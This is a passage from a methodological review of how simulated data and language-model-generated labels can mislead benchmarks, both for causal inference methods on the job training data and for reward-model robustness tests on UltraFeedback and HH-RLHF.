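In the table, "excess" is the percentage by which the chosen method's bias or error exceeded that of the best of the seven methods. A rank correlation of 1 means the ranking matched the real one, and −1 means it was the exact reverse.

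| Way of choosing | Excess bias | Rank correlation for bias | Excess mean squared error | Rank correlation for mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo design | 3,067% | −0.21 | 18% | 0.60 |
| Structured design | 3,766% | −0.37 | 16% | 0.64 |
| Bootstrap | 1,000% | 0.02 | 8% | 0.83 |
| Random choice | 1,184% | 0 | 142% | 0 |

The percentages for bias are so high partly because they are relative to the best method's bias, which was only $16. The placebo design's choice had about $490 more bias than the best method, the structured design's about $600 more, and a random choice about $190 more. The negative rank correlations do not depend on that small denominator. They show that, on average, the simulators ranked more biased methods above less biased ones.

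Both simulators ranked methods by mean squared error far better than chance. Variance made up most of the error in these data. Even the method with the lowest variance had a variance of about 454,000 squared dollars, whereas a bias of $200 adds only 40,000 to the error. The simulators reproduced the variances well, so their mistakes about bias had little effect on the rankings. But the bootstrap also captures variance, requires fewer decisions from the researcher, and led to better choices of method.

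Advani and colleagues ran two more tests to answer possible objections. Because the estimate of $1,794 is uncertain, they replaced the trainees with members of the randomized control group, who had received no training, so their true effect was exactly zero. The least biased method was now off by $954, which made the excess bias smaller in percentage terms. The placebo and structured designs still did worse on bias than random choice, with an excess of 30% and 42% respectively, compared with 19% for random choice. On mean squared error, they again did better than random choice but worse than the bootstrap.

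The other objection was that trainees may differ from survey respondents in ways that the data do not record, in which case none of the seven methods could be expected to work. The last test therefore used an artificial population without such differences. The structured and placebo designs were both still slightly worse than chance on bias. However, the structured design's excess mean squared error was 90%, compared with 260% for the placebo design, 276% for the bootstrap and 683% for random choice. A fitted simulator can therefore beat the bootstrap, at least when the data record everything that matters.

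All three tests use the same programme and the same seven methods, so simulators might perform better on other data. Advani and colleagues advise researchers to run several methods and compare the estimates, because they found no reliable way to pick one.

### Simulators that learn from the data

The simulators in those tests were simple. Generative models, such as the neural networks that produce realistic artificial images, can imitate a dataset much more closely.

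Athey and colleagues alternately trained two networks, one to produce artificial records and one to measure how far those records were from real ones, until the artificial records resembled the job training data. They then generated a million artificial people, each with both potential outcomes, and compared 13 methods on samples from this population. They wanted to leave researchers less freedom to choose a simulation that favors their own method.

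Some of Athey and colleagues' conclusions held up when they changed the networks. Methods that model both the outcome and the chance of treatment generally did well, but the exact ranking was less stable. With the CPS comparison group, weighting based on a simple model of the chance of treatment had the lowest error of the 13 methods, at about $510. When they rearranged the sizes of the networks' layers, that error rose to $1,150 in one of two variants, and the method fell to ninth place.

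Neal, Huang and Raghupathi (2020) introduced RealCause, a simulator that keeps the real covariates and learns from the data how to generate treatments and outcomes. One part of its network predicts each person's chance of treatment, and two others predict the distribution of outcomes with and without it. In early experiments, a network that took the treatment as another input tended to underestimate the effect, so Neal and colleagues adopted TARNet's structure, which has separate layers for the treated and untreated outcomes. After fitting the simulator, users can adjust the overlap between treated and untreated groups, the size of the effect and how much it varies between people.

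The evidence for RealCause mostly concerns realism. Neal and colleagues fitted it to eight datasets and ran statistical tests for differences between real and simulated records. Only two tests found a difference, both on the PSID version of the job training data. Several of the same tests rejected a cruder linear simulator on some datasets, so they can detect a bad fit. But they did not reject it on IHDP, where an exponential curve generates the untreated outcomes. On the five datasets with known effects, RealCause's average effect was close to the true one. None of these results show whether methods would rank the same on RealCause's data as on data from the real process.

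Neal and colleagues then used RealCause to compare more than 1,500 combinations of methods and settings. They found that for a given type of outcome model, settings that gave better outcome predictions usually gave better effect estimates too. Analysts can measure prediction error on real data, so they could use this finding, but it depends on RealCause having learned the right effects.

*Validating Causal Inference Methods* (Parikh, Varjao and colleagues, 2022) tested the rankings produced by a simulator called Credence. Credence uses variational autoencoders, which are networks that compress each record into a few random numbers and learn to rebuild it, so that fresh random numbers produce new records. The user supplies one function for the treatment effect and another for the bias from unrecorded confounders. Training penalizes departures from these functions as well as from the data.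 The user can therefore check which method would do best if the effect were zero, or if hidden confounding were severe.

Parikh and colleagues invented two processes, drew a sample of 2,500 records from each, and fitted Credence to each sample under three sets of assumptions. In the first process, an S-learner with boosted trees was the most biased method, and Credence gave the same result under two of the three sets. In the second, matching treated and untreated people with similar chances of treatment was highly biased, and Credence gave similar results under all three. One of the sets under which Credence succeeded wrongly put the effect at zero. Parikh and colleagues conclude that Credence can recover the true ranking when the user's assumptions broadly match the real process. They could check that match because they had invented the processes, but an analyst with real data usually can't.

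The results on real data are harder to interpret. Parikh and colleagues describe the rankings from Credence and from the experiment as largely similar on the PSID version of the job training data, except on the variance of the estimates. But all the methods had about the same average bias relative to the experiment, so there was little difference to rank them by. In their other example, a class-size experiment in Tennessee schools, estimates from a non-randomized comparison group differed significantly from the experimental result, possibly because the schools in the experiment were not representative.

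### What a close fit leaves open

Xu (2026), in *Generative Synthetic Data for Causal Inference*, gives a formula that explains how a simulator can match the records closely and still get the effect wrong. Let m(x) be the mean outcome among all people with characteristics x, treated or not, let τ(x) be the treatment effect for them, and let π(x) be their chance of treatment. If a fitted model is off by Δm(x) on the mean outcome and by Δτ(x) on the effect, the part of its squared prediction error that better fitting could remove is

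E[Δm(x)²] + E[π(x)(1 − π(x))Δτ(x)²]

Errors in the effect add to the prediction error in proportion to π(1 − π), where π is the probability of treatment. This weight is 0.25 if half the people receive treatment and about 0.01 if 1% do. In the CPS version of the job training data, trainees make up 1.1% of the records, so getting everybody's effect wrong by $1,000 adds no more to the prediction error than getting everybody's mean outcome wrong by about $100. A small enough prediction error would still ensure that the effect is right, but with so few trainees it would have to be very small.

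Xu also ran simulations in which a language model generated complete records. A predictor trained on these records did well on real data, but one standard method estimated an effect of 0.51 from them when the true effect was 0.42. When Xu let the language model generate only the covariates and fitted a separate model for the outcomes, that method's mean squared error fell from 0.0108 to 0.0005. With some methods, though, the fully generated records gave better estimates when the treatment effect was simple.

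RealCause may have learned a badly wrong effect from the job training data. In Neal and colleagues' results for the CPS version, four S-learners have exactly the same error, $7,135.67, with no variation between samples. They presumably ignored the treatment and always estimated an effect of zero, which would make the simulator's average effect about $7,136, positive or negative. The experiment's $1,794 is an average over trainees, while RealCause averages over everybody in the data, so the two need not match. Still, it is hard to believe that a work experience programme would change typical survey respondents' earnings, which were about $15,000 in 1978, by nearly half.

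Simulating an effect of the wrong size can change the ranking. Those four S-learners ranked near the bottom, while the best method had an error of about $1,600. If the true effect were $1,794, an estimate of zero would be off by only that amount, although the other methods' errors would change too. Yu and Sun's results on real experiments, where an S-learner performed best most often, suggest that methods with small estimates should rank higher.

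Poinsot and colleagues found that RealCause's effects also depend on chance. On one set of IHDP outcomes, they reproduced the published error of 0.17 in the average effect, where the true effect was 4.02. But over 20 random seeds, the error averaged 0.38 and reached 1.77. With one seed and 100 different sets of IHDP outcomes, the error averaged 0.95 and reached 9.45. The best method under one seed or set of outcomes could be among the worst under another.

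They also suspect that RealCause may favour methods that share its assumptions. *Improving the Generation and Evaluation of Synthetic Data* (2025) calls this congeniality bias and gives the example of a simulator that takes its outcomes from an S-learner, which might make effects easier for other S-learners to estimate. By the same reasoning, RealCause could favour TARNet and DragonNet, whose structure it shares. Neither discussion includes a measurement of such an advantage. Poinsot and colleagues did demonstrate instability, which researchers can reduce by averaging over many seeds, but averaging would not remove any systematic advantage TARNet had.

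de Vassimon Manela, Battaglia and Evans (2024), in *Marginal Causal Flows for Validation and Inference*, fix a narrower weakness. They point out that simulators such as Credence treat the user's chosen effect as a target for training, so the user has to check afterwards whether the simulated data contain it. Pushing harder towards the target can also worsen the fit. Their own simulator, Frugal Flows, starts from the chosen average effect and builds the rest of the distribution around it, so the effect holds exactly. This gives researchers a reliable answer to score methods against, but a method's bias on the simulated data can still differ from its bias on the real data.

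Realistic inputs and outcomes that pass tests of realism therefore do not guarantee that a benchmark will rank methods correctly. A ranking depends on the methods' errors, and some parts of those errors are easier to estimate from real records than others. Analysts can learn how much an estimate varies by resampling their records, but bias depends partly on outcomes that nobody observed. A simulator can thus predict mean squared error fairly well in a small sample but poorly in one so large that only bias matters. It can also get averages right while getting individual effects wrong. In the published IHDP run, RealCause's average effect was off by 0.17, but its typical error for an individual infant's effect was 51.5.

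A reward model benchmark can fail in the same way even if every prompt and response is real. It might rank two models correctly on familiar pairs but wrongly on pairs that break a correlation, so checking its rankings on familiar pairs would not be enough to support a claim about robustness.

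## Reward models tested on labels that a language model supplied

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's two experiments test reward models on pairs that break a correlation in the training data. The prompts and responses are real, but a language model supplied many of the judgements behind the labels. It scored each response in the UltraFeedback experiment, where a formula turned the scores into labels, and chose between two responses in the HH-RLHF experiment. Van der Schaar also co-wrote the papers that traced TARNet's success on IHDP to the benchmark's formulas, so it is fair to ask the same questions here.

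### Labels computed from scores

In all four UltraFeedback training sets, the label rule gives truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction following a weight of three quarters. GPT-4 assigned both scores, so "truthful" here means truthful in GPT-4's judgement. The table compares accuracy on familiar pairs, which resemble the training data, with accuracy on conflicting pairs.

| Correlation in training | Familiar pairs | Conflicting pairs | Gap in points |
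|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% | 4.8 |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% | 8.1 |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% | 9.8 |

The 4.8-point gap in the first row arose without any training correlation, because conflicting pairs, in which each response is better on one quality, are harder: their rewards are closer together. Suppose one response scores two points higher on truthfulness and the other scores one point higher on following instructions. The second response's reward is higher by only 3/4 − 2/4 = 1/4 of a point. If the first response had both advantages, its reward would be higher by 5/4. When the two differences in quality are independent and normally distributed, the average difference in reward is 42% smaller on conflicting pairs than on agreeing ones, where the same response is better on both qualities.

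That leaves the growth in the gap, from 4.8 to 9.8 points, as the most that the training correlation could explain. But even a reward model that learned exactly the same thing from every training set would show a growing gap, because the familiar pairs change too. By the formula given earlier for normally distributed differences, half the familiar pairs conflict at a correlation of 0, but only 14% do at 0.9. To average 69.3% in the first row, the model must have been right on about 74.1% of agreeing pairs. If it kept its accuracy on both kinds of pair, its score on the familiar pairs at 0.9 would be

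0.14 × 64.5% + 0.86 × 74.1% ≈ 72.7%

and the gap would be 8.2 points, although nothing about the model had changed.

The fall in accuracy on conflicting pairs, from 64.5% to 57.8%, is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how many familiar pairs conflict. It is still open to question because accuracy on familiar pairs fell to 67.6% when it should have risen to nearly 73% as the harder pairs became scarcer. By the same arithmetic, accuracy on agreeing pairs was about 69% in the last row, five points lower than in the first. This is a rough estimate, since UltraFeedback's scores can tie and aren't normally distributed, but it's hard to avoid the conclusion that accuracy fell.

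Learning the wrong weights shouldn't cause this, because the same response in an agreeing pair is preferred under any positive weights. The agreeing pairs in the highly correlated set may have been harder. UltraFeedback has a correlation of 0.63, so reaching 0 or 0.9 requires picking pairs selectively, which may also change how far apart the two responses are in quality. If the agreeing pairs were simply harder, the conflicting pairs could still give a fair measure of the damage. Alternatively, the highly correlated training set may have produced a worse reward model overall, in which case part of the 6.7-point fall has nothing to do with conflict. Scoring all four models on one fixed set of agreeing pairs would distinguish these explanations.

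An earlier experiment supports the idea that conflicting pairs carry the useful information. In *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024) used UltraFeedback to simulate two types of user, one who always picks the response with the higher helpfulness score and one who always picks the response with the higher honesty score. Their reward model receives up to ten of a user's choices and predicts the next ones. An ordinary reward model, trained on both types of user with only conflicting pairs, averaged 50% accuracy because the two types chose opposite responses in every pair.

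They also worked out how well anyone could identify the user from a single choice. An agreeing pair gives no information, so a guess based on it is wrong half the time, while a conflicting pair settles the matter. The error rate is therefore half the share of agreeing pairs, which for normally distributed scores with correlation c is

1/4 + arcsin(c)/(2π)

This is 25% when the two scores are independent and 37% when their correlation is 0.7. Kobalczyk and colleagues then trained three models on UltraFeedback data in which 50%, 75% or 100% of the pairs conflicted, and tested how well each predicted choices between conflicting responses. The model trained on 50% conflicting pairs did significantly worse than the other two.

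This task differs from learning how heavily to weigh two qualities, but it depends on the same scarce evidence and the same kind of simulator. The simulated users follow one score exactly and never get tired or change their minds, whereas a real person who mostly wants helpful answers will still object to some dishonest ones. Kobalczyk and colleagues call UltraFeedback simplistic and say the method needs tests on larger datasets and language models.

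The UltraFeedback experiment with the weighted sum supports an existence claim. It also gives reasonable support to the mechanism claim that correlated training data make reward models worse on conflicting pairs, though a fixed set of agreeing pairs would make that support much stronger. The experiment cannot show which training method is more robust, because it uses only one. It also cannot show the size of the effect on human judgements, because it uses a formula with weights of one quarter and three quarters.

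Some of the 0.63 correlation might come from the grader, because GPT-4 scored both qualities and a grader's favorable impression of an answer may raise all its scores. If so, human scores for the two qualities would conflict more often on the same responses.

### Why GPT-3.5 relabelled half of HH-RLHF

The second experiment uses a version of HH-RLHF that other researchers had altered for a different purpose. HH-RLHF contains conversations between a person and an AI assistant, each with two options for the assistant's last response. Anthropic, which made the dataset, asked raters to choose the more helpful and honest response in one part of the data and the less harmful one in the other.

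*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, which is anything that influenced the labels but that the reward model doesn't receive. In one example, a company trains a college-advice chatbot on feedback from mostly high-income customers. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The few students who need the grant lose a lot, but a comparison records only which response somebody preferred, not how much it mattered to them.

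They proved that standard training on such mixed data ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats another. HH-RLHF seemed convenient for studying this because a single reward model trained on the whole dataset isn't told whether a rater was judging helpfulness or harmlessness.

With the original labels, though, the prompt usually revealed the objective. Most prompts in the helpfulness part were ordinary questions and requests, while most in the harmlessness part were people's attempts to provoke harmful answers. Reward models learned to tell the two types apart and scored ordinary requests by helpfulness and provocative prompts by harmlessness. In the terms used for treatment effects, the two objectives had almost no overlap in prompts.

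Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore picked half of the dataset at random and had GPT-3.5 relabel it, judging the helpfulness pairs by harmlessness and the harmlessness pairs by helpfulness. Both types of prompt then had labels of both kinds, so a model could no longer infer the objective from the prompt. The researchers based GPT-3.5's instructions on the ones Anthropic had given its raters, and asked it to explain its reasoning before choosing response A or B.

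On the resulting data, the reward model trained on both objectives scored the harmful response higher for 25.1% of a set of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a language model into answering harmful requests. A reward model trained only on harmlessness labels did so for 3.7%, and one trained only on helpfulness labels did so for 52.4%. However, the harmlessness model was no use for judging helpfulness, with 49.5% accuracy compared with 68.2% for the model trained on both.

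Here, the simulated labels were used only for training. The jailbreak test used pairs in which one response was plainly safe and the other was not, and the helpfulness test used human raters' choices. A reward model therefore could not have scored better on either test just by learning any odd habits GPT-3.5 had as a rater. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment does not rule this out.

### What the 63% agreement covers

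To check the labels, Siththaranjan and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's labels with those of the human raters on the same objective. The two agreed on 63% of pairs, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing but is similar to the agreement between Anthropic's own researchers and its raters.

The 63% agreement between GPT-3.5 and the human labels is consistent with different levels of accuracy for GPT-3.5. If the human labels were always right, GPT-3.5 would be right 63% of the time. If people and GPT-3.5 were equally accurate and their mistakes were independent, each would be right about 75.5% of the time, because 0.755² + 0.245² ≈ 0.63. How much this disagreement could distort a comparison between reward models depends on whether the models make the same mistakes as GPT-3.5.

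The comparison also tests different labels from the ones GPT-3.5 supplied for the altered dataset. The 63% comes from pairs that GPT-3.5 judged by their original objective, for which human labels were available. For the altered dataset, GPT-3.5 judged pairs by the opposite objective, which had no human labels. GPT-3.5 could be decent at judging which response to a provocative prompt is less harmful but poor at judging which is more helpful.

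Harmlessness labels on ordinary requests are especially doubtful. The researchers ask GPT-3.5 which of two responses is more harmful, then label the other one as more harmless. If the prompt is a request for a pancake recipe and both responses are harmless recipes, GPT-3.5 still has to call one of them more harmful, because its instructions don't offer a tie. The researchers' list of harmful behaviour also includes responses that are "inappropriate and unhelpful", so the harmlessness label may go to the more helpful recipe, which a helpfulness rater would also have picked.

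If that happens often, the two objectives conflict much less on ordinary requests than on provocative prompts. A reward model could then get many harmlessness labels right by judging helpfulness. An average over both types of prompt would hide this, so it would be better to report accuracy separately for each type.

### Three reward models

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used the relabelled data to control how often the objective matches the type of prompt. A pair is consistent if it is judged by the objective its prompt was written for, as when an ordinary request is judged by helpfulness, and inconsistent if it is judged by the other objective. In this experiment, ρ is the share of consistent pairs in the training data, not a correlation.

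At ρ = 0.5, the prompt carries no information about the objective and there is no confounding. At 0.8, four out of five pairs are consistent. At 1.0, every pair is consistent and overlap fails completely. The experiment measures how well reward models predict the labels of inconsistent pairs as these pairs become rarer in training.

They compared three models:

- Base uses a single network for both objectives.
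- Multihead has shared layers that turn the text into a representation, followed by a separate output for each objective.
- Adversarial is Multihead with one more term in its training loss. A second network predicts the objective from the shared representation, and training pushes the shared layers towards a representation from which that prediction fails.

Multihead has the same layout as TARNet, with the two objectives in place of treatment and no treatment. Base is closer to an S-learner, which also uses one model for both conditions.

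When ρ is high, the helpfulness output is trained mostly on ordinary requests, so it may come to rely on features that work for those requests but mean something different in a provocative prompt. The adversarial term is meant to prevent this. If the objective can't be predicted from the representation, the representation should also contain less information about the type of prompt, and the outputs then have to rely on features that both types share.

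This has a potential drawback, because the right response can depend on the type of prompt. Refusing to help is usually a bad response to a request for a recipe but may be a good one to a request for a weapon. A representation that entirely dropped the distinction between types of prompt would make the two refusals hard to tell apart. Experiments are needed to determine whether the benefit outweighs this drawback.

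### How much of the lead comes from confounding

Adversarial leads Base by 4.6 points on inconsistent pairs at ρ = 0.8, but the results without confounding make it much less clear that Adversarial handles confounding better.

| Lead on inconsistent pairs, in points | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial over Base | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| Multihead over Base | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Adversarial over Multihead | 0.8 | 2.7 |

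With no confounding (ρ = 0.5), Adversarial already led Base by 3.7 points on inconsistent pairs and 5.4 points on consistent pairs. At ρ = 0.8, its lead on inconsistent pairs was 4.6 points, so only 0.9 points of that lead, or about a fifth, appeared as confounding increased. The average lead across both kinds of pair at ρ = 0.5 was also about 4.6 points.

A lead in accuracy is useful to someone choosing a reward model, whatever its source, but a more robust model should also lose less accuracy as ρ rises. Between ρ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8, Adversarial lost 0.9 points less than Base on inconsistent pairs, while Multihead lost 1.0 points more. By this measure Multihead is less robust than Base, although it is more accurate at both settings. At ρ = 0.9, Multihead's lead over Base had shrunk to 0.4 points.

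A likely reason is that separate outputs divide the training data. At ρ = 0.8, only about a fifth of the examples for the helpfulness output come from provocative prompts. A network that handles both objectives together may learn more from the other examples.

The comparison between Adversarial and Multihead is the most informative because they differ only in the adversarial term. At ρ = 0.5, the text doesn't reveal the objective, so the term has very little to remove and should make very little difference. Adversarial led by 0.8 points. At ρ = 0.8, the term has something to remove, and the lead grew to 2.7 points. This is the expected pattern if the term works for the reason its designers give.

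The changes are small, however. With 2,000 test pairs, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 1.1 points from the choice of pairs alone. Testing two models on the same pairs reduces the noise in the difference between them, but variation between training seeds adds some back. An increase of 1.9 points would need repeated training runs to be convincing, and an increase of 0.9 points would need more runs.

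All three models fail on inconsistent pairs at ρ = 1.0, where the training data contain nothing about how a helpfulness rater judges a provocative prompt. The adversarial term can change which features the model uses, but it can't supply the missing labels. Developers who collect each kind of label only for the prompts written for it have the same gap in their data, and the original HH-RLHF data come close to this.

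### A model that fits its test

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar based Multihead on a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. In the graph, the features of the text and the rater's objective together determine the label. Multihead likewise computes features first and then applies a separate output for each objective. The training data follow the same structure, with exactly two objectives. The researchers know which objective applies to every pair, and they set how strongly it correlates with the type of prompt.

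This resembles TARNet's advantage on IHDP, although the model matches the data less closely here. People and GPT-3.5 produced the HH-RLHF labels, and no formula guarantees that they used a shared set of features for both objectives. But a model built for two recorded objectives should do well on data that contain both.

The lead also appeared without confounding and on consistent pairs, as would be expected if it came mainly from a good fit to the data. Multihead's advantage over Base was larger at ρ = 0.5 than at 0.8 or 0.9, which is hard to explain if the layout protects against confounding. However, a good fit does not explain why the adversarial term helped more as ρ increased, since Multihead fits the two objectives in the same way.

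The adversarial term requires a record of the objective it is supposed to hide, but raters' objectives often go unrecorded. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters may interpret the same instructions differently and so follow different objectives without anybody noticing. They designed their method for this situation. It predicts a range of possible scores for each response, and the range should widen where raters with different objectives would disagree. One version, trained on both objectives, scored the harmful response higher for 32.1% of the jailbreak prompts when they used the average of the range and for 13.4% when they used the low end, with the same accuracy on helpfulness. The HH-RLHF experiment of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suits the adversarial term because the objectives are recorded, and the term's lead may not carry over to data without them.

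### When the labeller changes with the objective

There is a second explanation that the accuracies cannot rule out. By the descriptions in both papers, people labelled the consistent pairs and GPT-3.5 labelled the inconsistent ones:

| Objective | Ordinary requests | Provocative prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | People | GPT-3.5 |
| Harmlessness | GPT-3.5 | People |

Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.8 therefore ties the objective more closely to the type of prompt and also cuts GPT-3.5's share of the training labels from 50% to 20%. The share falls to 10% at ρ = 0.9 and to zero at 1.0, but GPT-3.5 supplies the labels for all the inconsistent test pairs.

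Suppose GPT-3.5's labels favor long answers more than people's labels do. A reward model trained at ρ = 0.5 can learn this preference from half of its examples. At ρ = 0.9, only a tenth of its examples show the preference, so its accuracy on the GPT-3.5 test labels will fall. This would happen even if confounding between prompts and objectives did no harm. The fall in accuracy on inconsistent pairs as ρ increases is therefore weaker evidence for a mechanism claim than it first appears.

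The objective and the type of prompt together determine who supplied the label, so the data contain no two cases that differ only in the labeller. Collecting more data of the same kind would therefore not help, and neither would a statistical adjustment for the labeller.

The change of labeller is a less natural explanation for Adversarial's growing lead over Multihead, because both models use the same training labels and the same test, but it could still contribute. If GPT-3.5 judged all prompts by surface features such as length or politeness, a reward model whose representation holds less information about the type of prompt might happen to suit its labels. People who pay more attention to what a prompt asks for might agree less with that reward model.

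Adversarial's 5.4-point lead over Base on consistent pairs at ρ = 0.5 does rest on human labels, so Adversarial's better general accuracy isn't just skill at predicting GPT-3.5. But consistent pairs don't break the link between prompt and objective, and there is no confounding at ρ = 0.5.

The researchers could remove this problem by having GPT-3.5 label every pair under both objectives and choosing which of the two labels to use for each pair. Raising ρ would then change how the objectives are distributed over the prompts without changing the labeller. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already asked GPT-3.5 for labels under the original objective to calculate the 63% agreement, so the change would need no new technique. If Adversarial's lead over Multihead still grew by about two points, the change of labeller could not be the cause. Testing whether the same lead appears on human judgements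 would still require people to supply the missing labels.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar present their experiments as illustrations of how naive reward models fail and how ideas from causal inference can make them more robust. They also stress the inherent limits of data collected by simply recording preferences, and recommend targeted interventions in data collection. The failure at ρ = 1.0 is a good argument for that recommendation, whichever of the three models is best.

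The HH-RLHF experiment supports the existence claim that a reward model can do well on the pairs it usually sees and fail when a rater applies the other objective. It offers some support for the mechanism claim that the adversarial term helps more as confounding increases, though the change of labeller could also explain this. The ranking claim that Adversarial is more robust than Base holds for GPT-3.5's labels by 0.9 points, after discounting Adversarial's general advantage. The experiment supports no size claim about human judgements, because no person labelled the inconsistent pairs.

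## When the labelling model and the reward model make the same mistakes

GPT-3.5 supplied every label on the inconsistent pairs in the HH-RLHF experiment. On the pairs with human labels, it agreed with those labels 63% of the time. Random errors, as explained earlier, would only shrink the gap between two reward models. Errors that a reward model shares with GPT-3.5 are worse, because the test counts them as correct. A reward model that always agreed with the human raters would score only 63% on GPT-3.5's labels, while one that always agreed with GPT-3.5 would score 100%.

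### How much sharing it takes to reverse a ranking

The condition below follows from the definitions of accuracy and covariance. It is a new derivation, not a result from the published studies.

Let a be the share of test pairs on which a reward model agrees with the human label, and s the share on which the label generator does. Let C be the covariance between the two being right, which is the share of pairs on which both are right minus the share we would expect if their errors were independent. Since there are only two possible labels, the reward model matches the generated label when both are right or both are wrong. The first happens on a share as + C of the pairs and the second on a share (1 − a)(1 − s) + C. Adding them gives

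accuracy on generated labels = (1 − s) + (2s − 1)a + 2C

Now suppose reward model A is more accurate than reward model B on human labels, and s is above one half. The generated labels rank A first only if

(s − 1/2)(a_A − a_B) > C_B − C_A

Errors shared with the generator can therefore reverse the ranking of the two reward models only if one model shares more of them than the other.

With s = 0.63, a small difference in covariance is enough to cancel A's lead. If A is right on 67.5% of the pairs and B on 62.5%, and their covariances are equal, A's 5-point lead shrinks to 0.26 × 5 = 1.3 points. B ties with A if its covariance is higher by 0.13 × 0.05 = 0.0065. In a test of 1,000 pairs, B would then agree with GPT-3.5 on 13 more pairs than if it shared no more errors than A. At accuracies near 65%, this difference in covariance corresponds to a difference in correlation of about 0.03.

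| Generator's agreement with people | A 5-point lead becomes | Covariance difference that cancels it | As a difference in correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 1.3 points | 0.0065 | 0.03 |
| 75% | 2.5 points | 0.0125 | 0.06 |
| 83% | 3.3 points | 0.0165 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 4.0 points | 0.0200 | 0.14 |

These figures treat the human label as correct, but a single human label is noisy. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 online participants to choose between responses. They agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time. Wu also secretly swapped some of their choices and asked them to justify the response they had rejected. The participants missed 91% of the swaps.

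Noise in the human labels makes the generator look less accurate than it is. If people and GPT-3.5 are equally accurate and err independently, 63% agreement means each is right about 75.5% of the time, as calculated earlier. A 5-point lead measured against the correct labels then shrinks to about 2.6 points instead of 1.3. Noise also increases C even if the two models share no flaw, because whenever the human rater picks the worse response, a good reward model and a good generator both count as wrong.

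In the HH-RLHF experiment, Adversarial scored 61.3% and Base 56.7% on inconsistent pairs with ρ = 0.8. If s = 0.63 and C = 0, the formula implies that they would score about 93% and 76% on human labels. The 93% is hard to believe, since Siththaranjan and colleagues' reward model trained on both objectives scored only 68.2% on human helpfulness labels. Either the reward models share some of GPT-3.5's errors, or noise in the human labels makes it look as if they do, or the 63% does not apply to these pairs. If GPT-3.5 is right 75.5% of the time, the same scores imply 72% and 63% on correct labels, which is believable even if the reward models share none of its errors. Adversarial's real lead could therefore be about twice the measured 4.6 points, or nothing if it shares more of GPT-3.5's errors than Base does.

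### Where shared mistakes come from

Language models learn from overlapping text, so a label generator and a reward model may share misconceptions from before either was trained on preferences. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more in their errors, as did accurate models from different companies.

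We can't use the 60% to estimate C. When there are only two responses to choose from, two models that are both wrong always make the same choice, so we need to know how often they are wrong about the same pair. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that would suit preference labels better. It is the share of cases with at least one of two models wrong in which both give the same wrong answer. According to the paper, agreement also depends on how attractive the wrong options are, so a high figure need not mean that two models are alike in general. For example, a long, confident and false response might mislead most models and many people.

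Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the correct ones. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They underrated more accurate models, which got no credit for correct answers to questions the judge had got wrong.

Polling several models does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the majority did not always choose that model's answer. A benchmark designer who takes the majority label from several language models may likewise remove their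 individual errors but keep the ones they share.

Reward models also inherit preferences from the language models they start from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten leading reward models to score one-word answers to 54 prompts, such as a request to name the greatest thing ever. Models built on Google's Gemma tended to score words about relationships, like "love", higher, while those built on Meta's Llama tended to score words about individual achievement and freedom higher. The same difference appeared between two reward models that one developer had trained on identical preference data, and it was already present in the original Gemma and Llama models.

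One-word answers are very different from ordinary conversations, so we can't tell from Christian and colleagues' result how many preference labels would change. But the result means that a Llama label generator could favour a Llama reward model over a Gemma one that people like just as much. The problem is smaller, but still present, when researchers compare two training methods on the same base model. Both reward models start with the same inherited preferences, but one method may remove more of them than the other.

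Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, passes on preferences more directly. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students' answers to two standard sets of questions against each other.

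Their leakage score compares the win rate a judge gives its own student with the average win rate that student gets from both judges. If GPT-4o gives its student 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and GPT-4o's excess is 10/50, or 20%. The score averages this excess over the two judges. For GPT-4o and Gemini, it was 23.6% with Mistral-7B as the student and 27.9% with Qwen-2.5-14B. But for GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero with both students, so training a student on a model's answers does not always raise the win rate that model gives it.

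Leakage scores depended heavily on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers. The table gives the average scores for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral-7B students.

| Judge's relation to the model that wrote the answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Much of the leakage seems to occur through style. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the responses to remove stylistic cues, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges were also poor at recognising their own students' responses, so their bias towards them probably didn't depend on recognition.

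The score compares judges with each other and not with people, so it cannot show which judge was wrong. A smaller analysis used human labels to count GPT-4's errors in comparisons where one response came from a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna. GPT-4 wrongly preferred the related model's response more often than it wrongly rejected it, by 17.8 percentage points. Adjusting GPT-4's scores using a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

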